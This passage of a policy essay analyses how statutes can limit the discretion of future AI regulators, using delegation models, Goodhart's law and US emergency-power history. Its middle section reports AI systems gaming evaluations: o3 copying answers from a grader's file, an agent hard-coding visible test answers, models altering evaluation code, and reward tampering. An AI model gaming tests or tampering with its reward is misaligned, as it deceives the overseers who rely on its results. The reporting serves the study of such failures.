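| 1% | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The ceiling on discretion falls quickly as the probability of a hostile successor rises from zero. A drafter who puts that probability at only 10 per cent should already set the ceiling almost a quarter below the top of the scale. At every probability between 0 and 100 per cent, a ceiling works better than giving officials either full discretion or none, so drafters usually don't have to choose between those two options.

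A ceiling does not prevent neglect, though. Suppose half of the hostile quarter are over-users, who always pick the strictest permitted level, and half are neglecters, who always pick the mildest. The best range then has a floor of about 0.27 and a ceiling of about 0.73, with an expected loss of 0.044. If the drafter sets only a ceiling, the best one is still about 0.73, but the expected loss rises to 0.064, and about two-thirds of it comes from neglecters who leave dangerous models alone. In a law, a floor is a minimum response the implementer must make. For example, the invented Model Safety Act might require the AI Safety Office to inspect any company that reports an escaped model.

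Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, reach a similar result in a more general setting. The writer of a constitution faces a future politician who knows the state of the world, such as how serious a military threat is, but who may be biased in either direction. They assume that all biases up to some maximum are equally likely, and that the constitution's writer is less uncertain about the politician than about the world. The best rule then has both a cap and a floor, each set half the maximum bias in from its end of the scale. If strictness runs from 0 to 1 and the bias could be as large as 0.2, the politician may choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

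They conclude that more uncertainty about the world calls for a wider range of discretion, and more uncertainty about the politician calls for a narrower one. AI policy involves plenty of both, so two people can agree that the future is very uncertain and still disagree about how much power a regulator should have.

### What legislatures do in practice

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that delegated authority to the executive, then subtracted an allowance for constraints. The allowance depended on how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as expiry dates, spending limits, reporting duties and appeals. The discretion score runs from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, many of them on tax, social security or the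 minimum wage.

Under divided government, when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress, laws scored about 0.04 lower on discretion, after adjusting for the committee that handled the bill and the complexity of the subject. This is a real but modest effect, roughly a fifth of the average score. There are conspicuous exceptions, such as Jimmy Carter, who got little discretion from a Congress his own party controlled, and Richard Nixon, who got a good deal from his opponents in his first term. As expected, Congress gave more discretion on complex subjects, judging by the number of hearings the committees held. Over the whole period, Congress delegated at a fairly steady rate but attached more and more constraints.

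The score counts all major provisions equally, which is an obvious weakness. For example, a clause that lets an official shut down an industry counts as much as one that lets the official choose the format of an annual report.

In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of a book first published in 2002, Huber and Shipan (2012) measure a law's detail by its word count, on the theory that a longer statute leaves less to the agency. Their book compares laws on the same subject in different places, so that differences in subject don't distort the result. For US states they chose laws on managed care in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and for parliamentary democracies they chose labour laws. Idaho, for example, wrote a short, vague law that let an agency set up managed care, while Texas wrote a long one that described what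 the system should look like.

According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of student notes on the book, legislators put more detail into laws when they disagree with the agency and when they have the capacity to write it. They put in less when they have other ways of controlling the agency or when the two chambers of the legislature disagree with each other. The point about capacity is worrying for AI. A legislature that distrusts the executive but has few people who understand frontier models may pass a broad law because its staff can't write a narrow one.

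Word counts are a crude measure too, since a long statute can still grant sweeping power. But *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* gets compatible results using software that parses the grammar of state laws to find who may do what. States wrote more detailed laws after reforms that made their agencies more independent, and they delegated more to governors when one party controlled both branches.

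Three different measures suggest that legislatures follow the ally principle, but they apply it to the current executive. A Congress that writes loose laws for a friendly president is responding to someone who will be gone within eight years, while the law may last for fifty. If the aim is to limit the damage from an unknown successor, the evidence suggests that drafters are least likely to remember the ceiling under unified government, when they most need to.

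### Drafters who hobble their own agency

Terry Moe, a political scientist, thought that some drafters go too far in the other direction. They know that their opponents will eventually control the agency they are creating. The most direct protection is to specify exactly what the agency must do and how, leaving future authorities little to decide. In a passage that Epstein and O'Halloran quote, Moe writes that "agencies are knowingly burdened with cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures" as a result. The drafters accept an agency that works badly even while their allies run it, because their opponents will find it hard to redirect.

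Wikisum's *Moe*, notes on a 1989 essay, records Moe's view that an agency's opponents constantly look for chances to impose structures that impair its work and open it to outside control. A bill usually needs some opponents' votes, so their demands get into the original design, and Moe thought original structural choices normally last longer and matter more than later ones.

This makes a clumsy AI law hard to interpret. Suppose a shutdown bill requires four agencies to agree before anyone can suspend a model. Supporters of AI safety might have added that requirement because they feared what the next president would do with the power, or industry allies might have added the same requirement to make sure nobody ever used it. A reader can still judge whether it hinders a hostile director more than a faithful one, but that depends on who runs the four agencies.

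Rui de Figueiredo objects that fear of losing office doesn't always lead to this behaviour. His paper *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* argues that earlier theories ignored differences in how likely each group was to win elections. He models politics as a repeated game in which groups in power decide whether to dismantle their rivals' programmes and whether to insulate their own, which protects them from later governments but makes them work somewhat less well. Two parties that alternate in office can keep a truce, in which each leaves the other's agencies alone and builds its own to work well, because breaking it would invite retaliation a few years later. A group that rarely wins has much less to gain from a truce, so when it does take office, it has good reason to lock in whatever it can.

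If that is right, how much procedure to put in an AI law depends partly on whether the major parties expect to go on sharing power, and on whether they still leave each other's programmes alone. The revocation of Biden's AI order suggests that they don't extend this restraint to AI executive orders, but it is weaker evidence about statutes. The underlying claim about electoral uncertainty is also hard to test. *Strategic Delegation?*, which describes an experiment with US state legislators, notes that political scientists disagree about how to define or measure either the uncertainty or the insulation.

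In the worked example, Moe's drafter chooses the fixed rule. That rule beats full discretion only if the chance of a hostile successor is above one in four, and it beats a well-placed ceiling only if a hostile successor is certain. A drafter who fears losing power therefore does better to limit how far the agency can go than to prescribe every step it takes.

### If the drafter cannot estimate the odds

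Nobody knows the chance that the official applying an AI law in 2035 will be hostile to it, but the best ceiling is not very sensitive to the estimate. If the drafter thinks the chance is 10 per cent and sets the ceiling at 0.76, but the true chance is 25 per cent, the expected loss is 0.041 instead of the 0.037 from a perfect estimate. Assuming that the chance is zero is a more serious mistake, because it more than doubles the loss.

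A drafter unwilling to guess how likely a hostile successor is can set the ceiling at 1/2. The expected loss is then at most 1/12 whatever that probability is, and it falls to 1/24 if the successor is certain to be faithful.

The drafter could also offer the successor a choice of regimes to make it reveal its aims, as some regulators have done with telephone companies. For example, a director might choose between moderate powers with few conditions and extreme powers with many. Tanner shows that such a menu doesn't help the drafter when the right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale and the loss is the square of the error. In that case, one ceiling for everyone is best, however many biases are possible and however likely each one is. A menu does help if the loss grows only in proportion to the error, but a drafter who worries about disasters presumably minds large errors more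 than that.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, that the drafter can say how likely each level of danger is. It returns to an implementer who always wants to be stricter by b, and seeks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed sets of permitted actions, full discretion is as good as any other if b is at most half the scale, and no discretion is best if b is larger. A ceiling can still be worthwhile, because a ceiling of 1 − b has the same worst-case loss as full discretion, b², and a lower average loss if all levels of danger are equally likely.

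He and colleagues also find that a drafter can do better by leaving part of the permitted set to chance. At b = 1/2, the best fixed set has a worst-case loss of 0.25, and their best random rule reduces this to about 0.17. Under that rule, the implementer can always choose a default level of 0.41, can never choose a level between 0.41 and 0.59, and is sometimes allowed a range of stricter levels, with limits drawn at random. The gap makes the implementer stay at the default unless the case for a stricter level is strong. If the drafter knows only the largest bias the implementer might have, the best rule is the one designed for that bias.

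No legislature is likely to hold a lottery over the powers of an AI regulator. A default followed by a gap is more practical. The regulator would routinely monitor every model and could suspend one, but would have no powers in between. This would restrain an implementer who tends to overreach a little, but a hostile one who always wants the strictest measure would choose suspension every time it could.

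### If some errors are much worse than others

Squared error treats too much strictness and too little as equally bad. Many people who work on AI risk would reject that, because a needless suspension costs money and inconveniences customers, while a missed danger could kill people. If too little strictness is instead w times as bad as the same amount of excess strictness, the best ceiling becomes 1/(1 + √(q/w)). With a one-in-four chance of an over-user (q = 1/4), the ceiling rises from 0.67 when w is 1 to 0.86 when w is 10 and 0.95 when w is 100.

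People often disagree about how strong a shutdown power should be. They may have the same view of future presidents and differ only about w, in which case arguing over how trustworthy officials are will not bring them closer to agreement. Even at w = 100, the best ceiling is below 1, although a drafter might reasonably ignore the last twentieth of the scale if they could not define it in legal language. Someone who thought governments would use shutdown powers to silence critics could put w below 1 and get a much lower ceiling.

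The model also assumes that the implementer learns the right level, but a careless one may not bother or may be unable to. An implementer who picks at random from the whole scale has an expected loss of 1/6, twice that of a rule fixed at 1/2. Discretion is only worth granting to someone who has the staff to use it. If the staff leave, as most did when the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters moved, the agency keeps its discretion without the knowledge that justified it.

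### If an order has more than one part

A real shutdown order has a target, a length, a list of prohibited activities and an effective date, so it can't be represented as a point on a line. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) extends the model to such decisions, where the drafter must choose a permitted region instead of two end points.

A hostile implementer can respond to a limit on one part of an order by going further on another. If a law limits suspensions to 30 days but doesn't limit their scope, for example, the implementer can order a very broad 30-day suspension. Suppose an order has two independent parts, each like the original example with a one-in-four chance of an over-user. Full discretion over both parts gives an expected loss of 0.167. The best ceiling on just one part reduces this only to 0.120, while ceilings on both reduce it to 0.074.

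The choice of which company to target is even harder to limit, because companies can't be ranked from mild to strict. No ceiling or floor would have addressed the complaint that the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 but left GPT-5.5 on sale. Addressing it requires a different kind of limit, such as a duty to treat similar models alike or explain why they aren't similar.

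### If the implementer ignores the limits

All of these calculations assume that a hostile implementer stops at the ceiling. The original example had one part and a one-in-four chance of an over-user. If half of the over-users ignore the limit and impose a full shutdown, the expected loss rises from 0.037 to 0.064, and about two-thirds of that loss comes from those who ignore the limit. The best limit also becomes looser, with the ceiling rising from 0.67 to 0.73, because the limit prevents less harm when some hostile officials disregard it but still restricts faithful officials just as much.

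Ordinary politics gives the drafter little help in enforcing a limit on discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that an agency can move policy away from what the legislature intended as long as the House, the Senate and the president can't agree to reverse it. If the hostile implementer is the president, or works for one who approves of the change, Congress would have to override a veto to reverse it. A court can enforce a limit in the text without waiting for Congress, but only if the text is clear enough for a judge to see when an official has exceeded it and somebody has the right to sue.

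## The parallel with objectives given to an optimiser

Designers of AI systems, like drafters of laws, often fail to write down everything they want. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, software tries many actions, a formula called the reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race.

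The points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. An optimiser is a system that pushes a proxy as high as it can, and whatever the proxy leaves out has no influence on its choices. If a statute resembles a reward function and an official resembles an optimiser, drafters could borrow remedies from AI research.

### How an incomplete objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot acts for the person using a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing this proxy as far as possible.

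Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This outcome may be harmless, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which it is harmful. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state. (Formally, the feasible states with welfare of at least u form a compact set, for every u.) The second is that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the first condition holds, then for any level of welfare, however bad, there is a floor low enough that the robot eventually pushes the person's welfare below that level. This is true whichever attributes the proxy mentions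 and whatever method the robot uses.

The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. It fails if welfare is a simple sum and the attributes trade one for one, because an equal gain elsewhere then offsets each loss.

The harm can take a while to appear. The paper's example is a website with four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its ranking software is told to maximise only the first two. Overall welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Maximising any other pair also ends in a loss. A drafter who reviewed such a rule early might conclude that it was working.

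### A budget shared among three tasks

Suppose the invented AI Safety Office divides its staff's time among testing models, following up accident reports and hearing companies' objections. The shares add up to 1, and welfare is the sum of their natural logarithms. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also allow negative amounts, which have no logarithm, but the reasoning is the same.) Welfare is highest when the shares are equal, at 3 × ln(1/3), or about −3.30.

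Suppose the legislature judges the Office only on testing and accident reports. With equal shares, this proxy is about −2.20. If no share can fall below 0.01, an optimiser gives 0.495 each to testing and accident reports and 0.01 to companies' objections. The proxy rises to −1.41, but welfare falls to −6.01 because companies' objections now get only a hundredth of the staff's time.

Lowering the floor to 0.001 would raise the proxy by only another 0.02 but cut welfare by a further 2.3. An optimiser would still make that change, and a legislature watching only the proxy would see a small improvement.

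### Limited impact and repeated correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in welfare. For example, if the Office starts with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and can't change the third, it moves to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and welfare rises from −4.02 to −3.73. They accept that this is hard, because the designer has to protect things that nobody listed.

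The other remedy is repeated correction, in which the person looks at the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because in the worst case the robot ruins an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off immediately. Correction works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world only slightly between checks, and receives a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most. The robot must also not interfere when the person changes its objective.

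Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each check, the person names the attributes where an extra unit is worth most and least, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Starting from shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the Office would first average the 0.2 and the 0.5 to 0.35 each, which raises welfare from −3.51 to −3.304. The next correction averages the 0.3 with one of the 0.35s and raises welfare to −3.298, close to the maximum of −3.296.

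### Contracts with gaps

Economists studying contracts met this problem long before AI researchers did. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. The parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show that reward functions go wrong for corresponding reasons, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Statutes have gaps for much the same reasons, and some of these gaps are deliberate, such as the discretion that the delegation model recommends.

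They also draw on work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less of the creative problem-solving that tests don't measure. A flat salary may work better. By the same logic, a legislature that judged the AI Safety Office by its number of inspections would get many short inspections.

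Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to decide in practice. A legislature that can amend a law but doesn't know what the agency is doing has only formal authority over the agency. Close supervision would inform the legislature, but it could also make a careless official more careless. In their model, an agent who expects a well-informed superior to intervene has less reason to investigate anything.

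### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as amplifying errors in an objective. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways it happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. The examples in the table are invented.

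| Kind | What goes wrong | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly | The company with the best safety score is partly the one whose score flatters it most |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | More documentation helps until engineers have no time left for testing |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Careful companies write long safety reports, but a long report does not make a company careful |
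| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A company trains its model to recognise the official test |

A careless official can run into any of these failures by accident, while a hostile one can look for them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the same distinction for systems with several agents, where the agents can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" such failures.

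A flawed proxy doesn't always do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores near the top go with worse results. Levy's cautious statistician also worried about the bell-curve assumption. The assumption is least safe with a hostile official, who picks the cases where the measure is most wrong.

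### Reward hacking in experiments

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed, and the designer has to change what it rewards. In other cases the scoring rule is reasonable but the environment allows the optimiser to get around the task, and the designer has to remove that workaround. Someone drafting a law likewise has to choose between restating its aim and removing a way around it.

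*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 AI models on multi-step computing tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain entries, but it found the grading system's answer file and copied the answers. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The figure was only 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. This points to reinforcement learning as a cause, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

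Thaman then hardened the environment with measures that included moving files out of reach and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models succeeded about as often as before. In the original environment, however, the two models that had used no exploits began to use them on harder versions of the tasks, in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of runs.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard tasks nearly every newer model tested still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

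In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, but the researchers withheld tests that combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably honest error, since weaker models had larger gaps. A legislature looking at an agency's good statistics and poor results would have the same trouble telling hostility from incompetence.

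The experiment closest to law is by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, removed the fixes, and trained a model to score well in simulations of the original rules. They didn't tell the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies matched 61.25 per cent of the historical fixes. Sampling the same model many times without further training matched 53.75 per cent, so much of the result may come from knowledge the model already had. When the researchers added new fixes, the model often obeyed the new wording but kept the same underlying strategy. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed its first success but had little effect on how many loopholes it found.

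In this experiment the model played the regulated party, such as an airline passenger looking for the cheapest fare, and never the official who applies the rules. The experiment is good evidence that literal rules encourage evasion, but only indirect evidence about a hostile implementer.

### Indifferent, careless and hostile

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls law and alignment "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same structure and that methods from one may well apply to the other. The claim is plausible for the paper's main subject, how to guide decisions in cases nobody foresaw, but too strong for a rule applied by someone who opposes it.

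In the budget example, suppose the careless official picks a permitted division of time at random, and the hostile one picks the permitted division with the lowest welfare. The table shows welfare when each task must get at least 0.01 of the staff's time, and when the minimum is 0.2.

| Implementer | Welfare, floor of 0.01 | Welfare, floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −3.30 | −3.30 |
| Careless (average) | −4.31 | −3.41 |
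| Indifferent optimiser | −6.01 | −3.44 |
| Hostile | −9.23 | −3.73 |

An indifferent optimiser damages only what interferes with its proxy, whereas a hostile official may damage the thing the law was meant to protect, and can study the text first to find the easiest way. A careless official usually does less harm than either in this example, because random errors are rarely extreme. But a hostile official who only wants to help a friendly company may be indifferent to everything else, and would then behave much like the optimiser.

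The higher floor helps against all three, but it protects hearings for companies only because someone listed them. No floor would cover a task the drafter forgot.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues use the comparison more loosely. Their "regulatory alignment problem" covers rules that don't achieve their stated purpose and purposes that conflict, as when protecting people's privacy makes it harder to check an AI system for bias. Based on the evidence in 2023, they doubted that restricting language models would do much to prevent bioweapons, since similar information was available elsewhere. Such a rule would achieve little even under a faithful implementer. Their concern about agencies without technical staff applies to careless implementers, but they don't discuss officials who work against a rule's purpose.

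### Courts, norms and penalties

People don't usually treat a gap in their instructions as permission. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this by comparing a human worker with a robot that earns reward only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A worker whose contract doesn't cover vases walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

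Law fills gaps in a similar way, because judges can ask what a statute is for and lawyers share rules of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts several of these rules for AI systems, such as reading a text as a whole and giving a repeated word the same meaning throughout. An ordinary reward function has no judge to interpret what its designer meant. This difference may shrink, since *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules, methods and concepts to guide AI systems.

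These supports work best on people who already accept the rule. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes obeying the law because of sanctions from seeing oneself as bound by it. A faithful official walks around the vase without being sued, while a hostile one weighs the likely penalty for breaking it, which may be small if the president approves. Courts can also be slow. A full lawsuit over the export controls of June 2026 could easily have taken longer than the 18 days they lasted. Reading a rule for its purpose can even widen a power, because a judge who gives great weight to national security may accept an order that the text barely supports.

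### An official can change the score

In Thaman's experiment, the final grading ran outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the models worked. A drafter can't isolate an official that completely. A director can revise a regulation that defines the agency's duties, and a minister can dismiss the people who check the results, as the acting Secretary of Homeland Security did with the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

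AI researchers call interference with the source of reward "reward tampering". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to a corporation that tries to influence lawmaking instead of just exploiting loopholes. Software and officials differ partly in their access to the source of reward, since some of Thaman's models altered evaluation code when they could reach it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) could still set aside deliberate manipulation because its models were too weak for it.

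### Which lessons carry over

Limits on impact carry over well from optimisers to misuse by implementers. A drafter can't list every interest that a shutdown order might harm, but limiting the order's duration and scope protects some interests that nobody thought of. Repeated correction also carries over if the implementer can't block it and can't do too much between checks. A president who can veto amendments can block correction, and a legislature that takes years to pass a bill gives the implementer time to do too much before it is corrected.

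Hidden checks are useful too, if the standard is public and only the timing or sample is secret. For example, an inspector could reopen a random selection of the accident reports that the AI Safety Office had closed. Drafters who amend a law after an abuse should ask how the abuse worked, because Liu and colleagues' model often got around fixes that changed only the wording.

Stating the law's aim more fully helps much less than the analogy suggests. It would correct an optimiser that merely lacked information, and it might help a careless official, but a hostile official has already rejected the aim. In that case, a fuller statement is useful mainly because it gives a judge something to enforce. Drafters also can't test a law thousands of times before it takes effect, as engineers test a system before release, because the official who will apply the law in ten years has not yet taken office.

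The analogy is weakest on neglect. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, switching the robot off is always safe, because the world then stays as it was. But an AI regulator that does nothing lets a company keep running a dangerous model. A director who ignores every accident report would satisfy any limit on the regulator's impact, so a drafter who relied only on such a limit would have no protection against neglect.

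## Limits written into the power

The delegation model treats a limit as a point on a scale, but a statute has to express it in words, and an official who dislikes the limit will look for a reading that weakens it. The invented Model Safety Act allows a suspension on evidence of "a grave risk to public safety". A hostile director could suspend a chatbot for spreading what the government calls election misinformation and argue, with some plausibility, that this is a grave risk. Drafters can tighten such wording with standard techniques, which officials have standard ways of getting around.

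### Grounds for an order

A closed list names the only grounds on which an official may act. For example, the Act could allow suspension only if a model has copied itself out of its developer's control or has given substantial help, in tests, with making weapons that could kill thousands. Misinformation isn't on that list, so the hostile director would have to stretch one of the two grounds to cover it. If the drafter adds "or any similar risk" to the end of the list, the director can claim that misinformation is covered without stretching either ground. The disadvantage of a closed list is that it omits dangers nobody foresaw. LawAI accepts that law will always have gaps, and expects clever AI systems to be good at finding them.

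An objective definition ties the grounds for using a power to facts that outsiders can check. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and a judge can examine the payments data. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which deals with imports that threaten national security, instead lets the president take such action as he "deems necessary", which a judge can hardly examine. An implementer can get around an objective definition by changing the measurement, for instance by choosing a test that a favoured company's model will pass.

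A statute can also list what a power does not cover. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) exempts films, publications and other informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block orders against the video app TikTok. An AI law could forbid any order based on the political content of a model's answers, which would hardly restrict a faithful director.

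### Duties, findings and proof

"May" gives an official a choice and "shall" imposes a duty, but "shall" does little to prevent neglect if disobeying it has no consequences. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 says that each house of Congress shall meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, and for decades both houses ignored it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act says that the president shall consult Congress before acting "in every possible instance", which leaves the president to judge what is possible. A stronger clause names the official, the deadline and what the official must produce, such as "The director shall publish a decision, with reasons, within 15 days of any escape report."

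Requiring officials to justify an order with a written finding prevents unexplained orders and gives judges a stated reason to test. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls the first Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census, which the Supreme Court rejected because the official reason was a pretext. If the law had not required a reason, the judges would have had nothing to compare with the evidence.

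Officials get around the requirement for a finding by using boilerplate. This is harder if the statute specifies what the finding must contain, such as the tests officials ran, the milder measures they considered and the reason similar models are exempt. A required reason for exempting similar models would have mattered in June 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued then that the rule of law requires treating like cases alike, which implied that the administration should have been sending letters to other AI companies too.

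The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a needless suspension does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous model running does w units. Suspension is worthwhile when pw > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + w). The ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", is therefore right only if the two errors are equally harmful. If leaving a dangerous model running is nine times as harmful as a needless suspension, the government should suspend the model when the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent.

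A hostile director can meet a standard that low with a thin report. One compromise is to accept weak evidence for a short first order and require stronger evidence for each renewal, because by then the government has had time to test the model. Making the developer prove safety is riskier, because a burden no company can meet, such as the guarantee officials first demanded of Anthropic, amounts to a ban.

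### Limits on what an order can do

A proportionality clause bars orders that are broader than their purpose requires. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign users, but Americans lost access as well. The clause would have required the Commerce Department to consider something narrower, such as a filter on hacking requests. An official can evade the clause by defining the purpose so strictly that only the harshest order achieves it. For example, if the purpose is to eliminate all risk of misuse, no filter is good enough. The clause works better if the statute defines the purpose and lists milder measures that officials must either try or reject in writing.

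Limits on the use of collected data matter because reporting duties give the government companies' trade secrets and details of their security weaknesses. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the basic idea of the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule but emphasised secure handling of what they reported. A statute can restrict the data to safety work and bar officials from passing it to competitors or to unrelated investigations, but a later statute can lift those restrictions. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for war purposes, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. Deleting data after a fixed period is safer, though it destroys evidence of dangers that build up slowly.

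An exclusive-means clause says that officials may impose a given restriction only under this law and its procedure. It directly counters redirection, such as the use of an export statute to take two AI models offline. The best-known American example is in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which covers domestic electronic surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency intercepted some international calls without the court orders that the Act required. The Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly permitted this when it authorised military force, and that the president had the constitutional power to do it anyway. In 2008 Congress responded to the first argument by requiring that any such permission be stated expressly in a statute. It could not resolve the second, because no statute can remove a power that the Constitution gives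 the president.

An exclusive-means clause in an AI law should name the other powers officials are likely to use instead, including export controls and emergency economic powers. Because the clause rules out those powers, officials facing a real danger will have no lawful way to stop it if the law's own grounds for action are too narrow.

### The National Emergencies Act and IEEPA

American emergency powers are a long-running test of several of these techniques. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that these powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution, so drafters could limit them as they chose.

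According to the journalist Becky Little, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which ended all four and set a procedure for new ones. The president declares an emergency, names the statutes he will use and publishes the declaration. The emergency ends after a year unless he gives notice that it continues. The Act does not define an emergency, and the president can renew one without new evidence.

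An emergency declaration gives the president powers scattered across other statutes. The Federation of American Scientists counted 123 emergency statutes in 2019. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself. IEEPA, passed in 1977, is the statute presidents use most. It also requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It then lets the president block or regulate a wide range of foreign transactions. Casey and Wilhelm (2022), of the Congressional Research Service, report that 37 of the 40 emergencies in force as of April 2022 cited it.

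### How Congress lost its cheap veto

As passed in 1976, the National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

The Supreme Court removed this option in 1983, in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay in the country. The House of Representatives overruled the judge by resolution, under a statute that allowed either house to do so. In *INS v. Chadha* the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The reasoning also covered concurrent resolutions, and in 1985 Congress amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

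*Chadha* reduced the support a president needed in Congress to keep an emergency going from half of one house to a little over a third of one house. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

Drafters of AI laws can easily repeat the mistake. The Center for American Progress wants to give the executive temporary power to restrict an AI model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and "congressional overrides". If the override is a resolution that the president can veto, it will rarely stop the president whose order it targets. The alternative is for an order to end on a set date unless Congress passes a law to extend it. *Chadha* allows this because the order ends without any action by Congress.

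### What easy renewal permits

The United States had 48 active emergencies in early 2026, by The Preamble's count. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property, and every president since has renewed it.

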